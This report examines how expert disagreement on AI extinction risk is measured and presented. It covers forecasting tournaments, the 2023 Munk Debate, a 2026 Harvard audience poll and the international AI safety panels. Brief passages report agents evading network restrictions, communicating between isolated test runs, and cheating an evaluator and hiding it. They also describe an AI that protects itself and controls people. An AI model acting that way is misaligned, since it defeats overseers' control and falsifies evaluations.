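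Combining the 10% and the 2% into one overall estimate requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP had earlier asked experts a different question, which was what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In the first release of their white paper, Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

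The answers to those two questions can differ a lot. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and 20% to see it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the panel's vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

A report that used her answer as a probability would overstate her belief by more than half. Another problem is that nobody knows how many people answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it, and others probably did too, because the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages.

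Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected the paper within weeks. It now says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The team defended the question because forecasts of the panel's 2030 vote can be scored, whereas people might never agree on whether progress "really" was rapid. That is a fair reason to ask about the vote, but adding a plain question about probability would have removed the confusion and shown how much weight the experts give to the 10% figure.

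### Whether track records can settle whom to believe

If one group had proved much better at forecasting, an organiser could reasonably give it more seats. By mid-2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute graded everyone's forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

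On AI, however, the experts did better. The questions covered scores on three AI benchmarks and when an AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave a 24.6% probability to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

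The experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture, and were right only about AI. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

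Superforecasters did worse in a more recent comparison by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. He found that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

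AI researchers have also made some poor forecasts. Todd cites one from the long-delayed 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey. The median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to grade, and he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so a skeptic might have chosen differently. Many of the items are also correlated, because a model that gets better at mathematics will beat the forecasts on several tests at once. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. But Alexander (2026) sees a pattern too. After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the methods that work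 in other fields seem to fail for AI. He notes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts deny that there is a problem.

Some concerned forecasters have made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes AI passing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. That is a good result for such a bold scenario, but one year of mostly correct predictions about capabilities does not show that they are right about what superintelligence would do.

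*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that superforecasters now expect AI to be more important by 2040 than they did in 2025. On a ten-level scale of technologies, their forecasts rose by 0.39 levels between the panel's first round in 2025 and its eighth in April and May 2026, about twice as much as the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts do. In the ninth round, they also put the chance of a major AI accident or attack by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. The two groups came closer together on these questions through nine months of news about AI than they had on extinction through four months of paid persuasion. A current estimate is therefore a better basis than the 2022 results for choosing a superforecaster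 to represent the skeptical view.

None of this shows which group is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament data between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Part of the reason is that the most and least concerned participants made similar short-term forecasts, so the outcomes of those forecasts couldn't show which group was right about long-term risk.

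Waiting won't do much to settle the disagreement, because both camps expect humanity to survive the next few years. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction by 2030 a 0.02% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 0.0001%. Survival to 2030 would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters' view over the experts' by only 0.999999 ÷ 0.9998, or about 1.0002. Even survival to 2100 would raise those odds by only about 3%, because the experts gave extinction by then a 3% chance. Forecasting skill is normally measured by checking hundreds of predictions against what happened, but extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

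A forecast about a mathematics benchmark tests how well someone predicts what AI will be able to do, while an estimate of extinction risk also depends on what goals AI systems will have, whether they could kill everyone, and whether governments would stop them in time. Someone can be excellent at predicting AI capabilities and poor at judging these other questions.

Poor forecasts of AI progress should still count against a risk estimate that relied on slow progress. A superforecaster who gave a low figure in 2022 because they expected decades of gradual improvement has lost some of their reason for it. In LEAP, the median expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five would give 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%, though this is only a rough guide because LEAP asked about a less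 extreme event. A skeptic whose low estimate relied on the difficulty of killing everyone has much less reason to revise it.

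## Two public events that polled the audience before and after

The Forecasting Research Institute's participants argued with each other for weeks and hardly changed their views. Some organisers of public debates measure how many people change their minds in one evening. In Toronto in June 2023, two concerned experts debated two skeptical ones, and the concerned side's share of the audience vote fell by three percentage points. At Harvard in March 2026, one concerned expert gave a talk and answered a moderator's questions, and the audience's average estimate of the risk rose by six points. The two events differed in audience, year, question and method of counting as well as line-up, so the line-ups may not explain the different results.

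### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a twice-yearly series in Toronto, put the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" to a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a call to pause AI research, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against. Mitchell had opposed a similar motion two years earlier on the Munk Debates podcast, where she and the computer scientist Stuart Russell debated whether the quest for "true AI" was a great existential risk, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

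Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian outlet where he was executive director. In those interviews, they set out their cases more fully than they could in six minutes.

Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might order an obedient AI to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that leave their decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until people are neither in control nor economically useful.

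Bengio relied less on particular scenarios. He argued that once machines smarter than people are easy to obtain, someone will almost certainly misuse them, through malice or misunderstanding. He said a machine without malice could also become dangerous, because surviving helps with almost any goal. It might protect itself and try to control the people around it in order to finish what they had asked it to do. He didn't know when such machines would arrive, but he would worry even if they were 20 years away, given how little the world had done about climate change in several decades.

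LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem." He said that nobody knows how to make human-level AI safe because nobody has invented it yet, and that demanding safe turbojets in 1930 would have been just as premature. He expected engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation, and improve them gradually. They would build machines with no desire to dominate anyone, and they wouldn't build any that they found they couldn't make safe.

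Mitchell said that AI systems have no desires or agency and that the press exaggerates what they can do. As an example, she cited a story that GPT-4 had hired a worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. She said that a person had actually suggested using a worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. She accepted that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but she didn't consider these threats existential, because she thought society's layers of institutions and technology protect it from sudden shocks.

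### Three positions on two sides

LeCun and Mitchell both voted no, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. LeCun thought human-level AI might be fairly close. Bengio named him among the experts who thought it could come within a few years, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports a talk in which LeCun gave a figure of five to ten years. Mitchell thought AI able to replace people across the board was nowhere near. Her view implies that LeCun's plans for making such AI safe were premature, and his timeline would remove her main reason for voting no.

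On timing, LeCun was closer to his opponents than to his partner. He also agreed with them that a badly designed AI could be dangerous. He told Griffiths that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would be "intrinsically unsafe" if anyone scaled them up to human-level intelligence. He didn't expect that to happen, and bet that something more controllable would replace them within five years, by June 2028. Companies are still building their leading systems on large language models. A listener who accepted everything LeCun said about safety but doubted his technical forecast would have had good reason to vote for the motion.

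On stage, Bengio pointed out that LeCun was proposing solutions to a safety problem, and so must think there was one. They disagreed partly about whether to assume the problem would be solved when judging the threat. Similarly, two engineers can both expect a cracked dam to be repaired in time and still disagree about whether it "poses a threat".

The skeptics also responded differently to the danger of malicious use. LeCun relied on very capable AI as a defence, arguing that good people outnumber bad ones and are better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. Mitchell assumed that AI would add fairly little to the danger. She considered malicious use the only plausible route to disaster, but doubted that AI would give anyone a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity.

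New evidence can therefore weaken one skeptical position more than the other. The Hugging Face hack, which no human directed, counted against the argument that AI systems are only tools and that a person types in every step. It weakened LeCun's argument much less, since he could blame poor containment. A vote for or against the motion doesn't show which of these arguments a skeptical listener had accepted.

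*Munk Debate on AI*, a short forum post, states a preference for a second skeptic who agreed with LeCun that advanced AI can easily be made safe. That would have made the debate tidier but left out Mitchell's view. The post also suggests debating whether to slow AI research, or whether to publish the most advanced models openly. Either motion might have divided the same four people differently. Mitchell, for example, told Griffiths that she was very optimistic about governments' efforts to regulate AI, and Bengio called regulation a huge part of the answer.

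### How the organisers counted the votes

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. Griffiths said the 92% figure might be a record for the series, according to Karl von Wendt's account, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).

The voting software failed at the end of the evening, so Griffiths held the second vote by show of hands. Von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage in the video and got almost a tie. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, reports that Griffiths called the result a draw for the time being and promised to email a ballot within 24 hours to everyone who had bought a ticket. People whose tickets were bought by someone else may never have received one.

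Von Wendt first reported a result of 61% to 39%, but the organisers later published 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for the side against the motion, while the blog Global Nerdy reported a gain of four points. Rounding could explain the discrepancy. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, but it would appear as a three-point fall from 67% to 64%.

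The number of people who returned the emailed ballot is unknown, and they may not have been typical of the audience. Even if nobody changed their mind, a small difference in response rates would be enough to produce the official result. For example, if 40% of the motion's supporters and 46% of its opponents returned a ballot, about 27 supporters and 15 opponents would have replied out of every 100 people in the hall, and measured support for the motion would have fallen from 67% to 64%.

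Even if everyone had voted both times, the swing would not show how many people had changed their minds. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) repeated a report in The Hub that "only 3 percent" of the audience had done so, but three points is the net change. It would be the same if three people in every 100 switched from yes to no and nobody went the other way, or if 36 switched to no and 33 switched to yes, in which case 69% of the audience changed sides. The truth was probably much closer to the first case, but the organisers would have needed to match each person's two votes to establish that.

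### What a swing measures

Munk Debates declares the side that gains votes the winner, so the skeptics won with 36% of the vote. A newspaper could accurately have reported either that skeptics won a debate on AI extinction or that nearly two-thirds of the audience considered AI an existential threat. Neither report would have been about experts, since the voters were people who had bought tickets to a debate, and nothing suggests that many of them worked on AI.

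The swing measures how one audience responded to four speakers. The audience would have heard the same speeches from two people on each side whether 95% or 5% of AI researchers agreed with LeCun, so we can't infer from the result how many did.

Equal numbers were roughly proportional if the field is divided at a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In that autumn's AI Impacts survey, 58% of researchers put the chance at least that high, which would give each side about two seats on a panel of four. If the dividing line were 25%, about one researcher in ten would be above it, and the concerned side's proportional share would be less than one seat.

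The motion didn't specify how likely a catastrophe had to be to justify a yes vote. Tegmark told the audience that his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun called the risk "negligible". Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% could honestly have voted either way. The motion also didn't include a date, so a listener who expected no danger for 50 years had to guess whether to vote yes.

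People could also change their vote without changing their opinion of AI. Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers chose the word "existential" on purpose, as a high bar. But by Video Highlight's account, he didn't formally define it for the audience until after the first vote, the opening statements and the rebuttals. Anyone who had voted yes because AI might seriously damage society should have switched to no on learning that "existential" meant extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. That switch would have counted as a success for LeCun and Mitchell.

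Reactions from people who followed the debate closely suggest that persuasion depends a lot on what a listener already believes. Von Wendt, who sides with the concerned experts and acknowledges his bias, thought Bengio and Tegmark had much the stronger arguments. In the MLST podcast's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the case for an existential threat largely speculative and complained that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism for extinction. A skeptical reader of von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, yet moved towards Bengio's position because the skeptics had only said things the reader already knew and agreed with. Someone counting votes would have taken this shift as a sign that Bengio had argued better.

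Von Wendt also speculated, and acknowledged doing so, that LeCun may have looked like the moderate because Mitchell dismissed the whole subject while Bengio and Tegmark were both alarmed. Von Wendt advised pairing Bengio next time with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Nate Soares's institute, so that Bengio would look like the moderate. If the theory is right, an organiser can move votes by changing the mix of speakers, without adding any evidence to the discussion.

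### One main speaker at Harvard

Soares's talk on 11 March 2026 was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. The organisers advertised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list, and about 180 people came. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

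Kestin put counterarguments to Soares that he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, and so may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values. Kestin and Soares call the conversation "two-sided", and it was fairer than an uninterrupted lecture. But Kestin was a moderator who raised objections and moved on, and Soares was the only speaker at the Harvard event trying to win the audience over. At the Munk Debate, Mitchell and LeCun could answer their opponents' replies, choose which weaknesses to press, and make closing statements.

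The survey was better than the one in Toronto. Attendees answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares matched each person's answers. The main question was the AI Impacts survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

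The poll had 129 respondents before the event and 113 after it, and 89 people answered both times. Among those 89, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated by treating each answer as the midpoint of its range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change, in points |
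|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All 89, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The paper's abstract gives the median after the event as 70%, and the conclusion says it rose from 50% to 70%. That makes the change sound bigger than it was. The ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so a median there can only stay the same or jump by 20, and it may jump because a few people near the middle of the group crossed a boundary. The mean moved by 6.4 points, and most people gave the same answer both times. If Kestin had held a yes-or-no vote on whether the risk was at least 40%, the yes side would have grown from 57% to 65%, a gain of about seven people.

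The scale may have pushed the answers up. Five of its seven ranges are entirely above 20%, and the middle one is labelled "roughly a coin flip". An attendee with no firm view might well choose the middle option. In the AI Impacts survey, where people typed in their own numbers, the median was 5%, the boundary between the two lowest ranges at Harvard. The two surveys also differed in wording and date and polled very different groups of people, so the scale is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The scale would affect the starting level more than the change, because people saw the same one both times.

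### Did the event change people's minds?

If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, 29 or more would have gone up only about once in 17,000 tries, so Kestin and Soares are right to rule out chance. They also conclude that a structured public event "can meaningfully shift risk perceptions", particularly among newcomers. That fairly describes these 89 people, but it leaves open what caused the shift.

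Soares's arguments may have caused the rise, as may the absence of an opponent. Some people might have raised their estimates after an hour of thinking about extinction, whoever was speaking. Others may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them, a possibility that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Attendees also knew that the organisers would compare their two answers, which could have encouraged them to change their estimates. The data can't separate these explanations because there was no comparison event at which a skeptic spoke for 13 minutes and then answered Kestin's questions. A good skeptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers 12 points in the other direction.

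Kestin and Soares also see signs of "belief updating" because people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. But people swayed by a good speaker would also become more worried and more certain. Confidence rose most among those who had known only a little about the subject. Hearing one side for an hour is a poor reason for a newcomer to feel surer, however good the arguments are, because the newcomer hasn't yet heard how an informed opponent would answer them.

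Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Opinion may have shifted since those polls, but a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title was likely to attract people who already took the idea seriously. Only four of the 89 people were undergraduates. Three-quarters agreed *strongly* with the statement beforehand, so the event had little room to raise agreement, which went from 93% to 96%.

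About half the people in the hall are missing from the matched results. Forty answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed. If nobody outside the matched group changed their mind, the average shift across the whole audience would be about three points instead of six.

The pattern by familiarity makes sense because people learn less from an argument they have already heard. It also fits the skeptical reader who moved towards Bengio because the other side had offered nothing new. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who learned a lot from the talk might have been more likely to conclude that they had known only "a little" before. That would produce some of the same pattern even if real familiarity made no difference. Asking the question before the event would have avoided this problem.

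The result for the ten "experts" calls for even more caution. They had rated their exposure to arguments about existential risk as "expert level", but they didn't necessarily do research on AI. None moved up and two moved down. If moves up and down were equally likely, two people who changed their answers would both move down one time in four. It is also not very surprising that nobody moved up. If each of the ten had the same 22% chance of moving up as people who had heard "a great deal", there would be no upward moves about one time in 12. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models. They call the finding tentative, and two people are too few to support this explanation.

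Soares, who leads an organisation that campaigns on this risk, wrote the paper with Kestin, who moderated the event. They published the result for experts, which is unfavourable to Soares's case, and they list most of the weaknesses described here. But the people who chose the questions, staged the event and interpreted the answers had all taken part in it, and an outside team might have emphasised a result other than the 70%.

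That 70% also depends on the assumption that AI development is unimpeded. Someone who puts the risk at 70% if companies proceed unimpeded and 10% if governments step in, and who thinks the two equally likely, has an overall estimate of 40%. The instruction also requires people who expect regulators to act in time, as Mitchell hoped in 2023, to set that expectation aside, while those who trust engineers to build AI safely without outside pressure, as LeCun does, can still answer "under 5%". The assumption suits Soares's argument, which is about what happens if nobody stops the companies. But a reporter who writes that a Harvard audience put the risk of extinction at 70%, without mentioning the assumption, is presenting a conditional estimate as a forecast.

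### An experiment that would isolate the line-up

Comparing the Toronto and Harvard events can't show whether an opponent on stage makes an audience less worried. To find out, researchers would need to change only the speakers and keep the audience, questions and event length the same.

Researchers could recruit people for a discussion of "new technology", so that the title didn't attract people already worried about AI, and randomly assign each person to one of four recordings. The first would show Soares with a moderator, the second a skeptic with the same moderator, and the third Soares and the skeptic on stage together. The fourth would be about something unrelated, to measure how much answers drift when people take the same survey twice. Comparing how answers changed in the first and third groups would show the effect of adding an opponent.

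The researchers should film several speakers for each position, because two skeptics such as LeCun and Mitchell might persuade different people, and a single speaker's result would mix the strength of the position with the speaker's charm. They should also film one version with three or more positions on stage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 100 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference between two versions. Recordings watched alone are better than live events here, because people in a hall hear each other laugh and applaud, so their results aren't independent. However, a recording may affect people less than a live event.

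The researchers should let people type in their own probabilities, with and without the assumption of unimpeded development, and repeat the questions a month later. They should also ask people to estimate what share of AI researchers would put the risk above 10%. Neither event included a question about perceived consensus, although the number of speakers on each side seems most likely to affect that belief. A debate with two speakers on each side could leave everyone's estimate of the risk unchanged and still convince the whole audience that experts are evenly divided.

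## Government-backed scientific panels on AI

A government-backed scientific panel is supposed to tell policymakers what the science as a whole supports, whereas the organisers of the Munk Debate openly picked each speaker to argue a side. Two international bodies now do this for AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto that AI poses an existential threat, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

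### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

Governments nominate advisers to the Safety Report but cannot veto its text. According to the abstract of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of its Expert Advisory Panel. The United States is not among the 29.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists comment on early drafts of the report. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, 24 senior advisers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". Since the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", a government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't block it. The writers jointly have "full discretion" over the content,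 and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

The report lists 33 writers besides Bengio, but its account of the process doesn't identify who chose them. Bengio leads the team, so he presumably had a large part in choosing it. The names should partly reassure a skeptic who suspects he picked people who share his fears. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who expect human institutions to slow AI's effects, were writers. The senior advisers included Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions assumed doom. They also included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are worried about AI risk. Neither Yann LeCun nor Melanie Mitchell, the skeptics in the Munk Debate, is among the writers, senior advisers or individually named reviewers.

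A disclaimer in the Safety Report states that the report may not represent the views of any contributor, or even of Bengio. The "over 100" experts who contributed may therefore each reject parts of the text, whereas people who sign an open letter endorse its wording. The Safety Report also describes no procedure for advisers to record a dissent.

### How the editions describe disagreement over loss of control

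The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, came out in May 2024. A passage headed "AI researchers have differing views on loss of control risks" calls the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious" and attributes concern to "a subset of researchers". The only indication of how many is that several hundred AI researchers had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which, as the report correctly notes, doesn't explicitly mention loss of control.

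The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is clearer. It states that opinion "varies greatly" and names three positions: "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is better than dividing experts into for and against, because it includes people in the middle. But each "some" could mean 5% of experts or 60%, and a reader with no other information might assume that the three groups are about the same size.

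Survey figures were already available. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 51% of the respondents who were asked gave at least a 10% chance that inability to control AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The question had its own problems, and a system could escape control without causing either outcome. A minister would still learn more from the 51% figure, presented with those caveats, than from three uses of "some".

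The 2025 edition also found "broad consensus" that general-purpose AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, a finding quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). So the experts mostly agreed about existing systems and disagreed about future ones, much as the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues did.

In the foreword to the February 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the team drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. Forecasts can show how widely opinions vary, which a list of positions can't. The executive summary is less specific. It says it is "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, but doesn't identify the most likely outcome. It also separates harms that are already happening from risks that "remain more uncertain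 but could be severe if they materialise". That distinction describes the state of the evidence but not how experts interpret it.

### Room for present harms

People who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms have more to object to in the 2026 edition, which covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, according to a footnote. Bengio explains the change in his foreword by saying that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work. This division makes sense for people who read both reports, but a minister who reads only the Safety Report will miss those four subjects.

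According to the table of contents, eight sections on particular risks fill about 51 pages. Loss of control gets eight pages, the most of any section. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and threats to human autonomy get about seven each, while criminal uses of AI-generated content, unreliable systems, and effects on jobs get about five each. Most of the space goes to risks other than loss of control, several of which are already causing harm.

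Loss of control takes up eight of those pages, or 16%. That is too much by the standard of the University College London survey, in which between 4% and 7% of researchers named existential risk, or alignment and control, as their main worry. But half of those asked in the AI Impacts survey put the risk of a disaster from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more, which makes eight pages hard to call excessive. Page counts are a crude guide, since a disputed subject takes longer to explain.

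### How the UN chose its 40 members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require the UN panel to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members chose Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended all 40 members to the Assembly. According to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies: the telecommunication agency ITU, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

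The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its preliminary report that the UN General Assembly appointed its members for their expertise in AI and related fields. It describes its membership as balanced by gender, drawn from all five UN regional groups, and covering technical AI, applications, safety and infrastructure, and policy and ethics. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each.

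On conflicts of interest, the panel reports that members serve in a personal capacity, follow UN rules of conduct, and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Industry ties do not disqualify anyone from membership. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that Jian Wang, one of the Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud.

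Opinion on catastrophic risk isn't among these criteria, but a panel of 40 is less likely than a panel of four to miss a minority view by chance. If selection were unrelated to opinion, a view held by one expert in five would be missing from about one in 7,500 panels of 40, compared with 41% of panels of four. Even a view held by one expert in 20 would have at least one supporter on 87% of panels of 40.

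But selecting members by region and discipline can indirectly change the mix of opinion. In the AI Impacts survey, the median risk estimate among respondents who took their first degree in Asia was twice that of Europeans and North Americans. A panel with more Asian members could therefore be more worried than one drawn from the usual American and European institutions. Including specialists in ethics or health might also shift the balance, in either direction. The panel's report gives each member's country but not their estimate of the risk, so readers can't check the panel's balance of opinion.

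Public statements help to classify a few members. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, Bengio told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", so he clearly counts as concerned. Ressa is harder to classify, because Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes her as saying that the risks "are too high" without specifying which risks. Another member, the AI engineering researcher Qinghua Lu, has said that aviation and medicine offer proven ways to manage danger, but that these may not be enough as AI agents become more capable. That remark doesn't show how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

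The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes its objection as mandate overreach. That objection is about what the UN should be doing, and it would apply whatever the panel members' views on AI risk.

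Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that scientific panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. He says they lose authority when the two fall out of balance. Members from every region help with legitimacy, because governments are more likely to trust a body that includes people from their part of the world. Credibility on catastrophic risk also requires an accurate account of how experts disagree.

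### What the UN panel has written about disagreement

The panel's mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". Its preliminary report does this well for economics. It warns that forecasts differ by an order of magnitude, and contrasts an estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises tenfold. It also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, and explains that the respondents disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI and much less about whether AI will advance.

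Experts disagree about loss of control, but the report doesn't mention this. The middle half of AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment within 100 years ran from about 0.1% to 20%. The report states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency, that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A separate list of seven subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions includes jobs, the environment and biological weapons, but not loss of control. A reader could easily conclude that experts disagree about AI's effect on productivity but agree about the danger of losing control.

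The members may well agree with every sentence about control. LeCun himself said in 2023 that nobody knew how to make human-level AI safe, because nobody had invented it. Someone can accept that reliable methods are lacking today and still expect engineers to find them in time. The panel also calls its report a "broad consensus" and says no member has to endorse every point. The members had only about three months to finish it after first meeting in March 2026, and they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Their next annual report is due by May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

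The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel may not assess the danger of a war fought with AI weapons. The general extinction question in the AI Impacts survey covered that danger.

The panel came closer to presenting rival views in September 2026, when it published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief's summary reports that between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two interpretations. The "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which is close to LeCun's view. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that the way companies now train agents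 can lead them to pursue goals nobody intended and hide what they do, which is close to Bengio's view.

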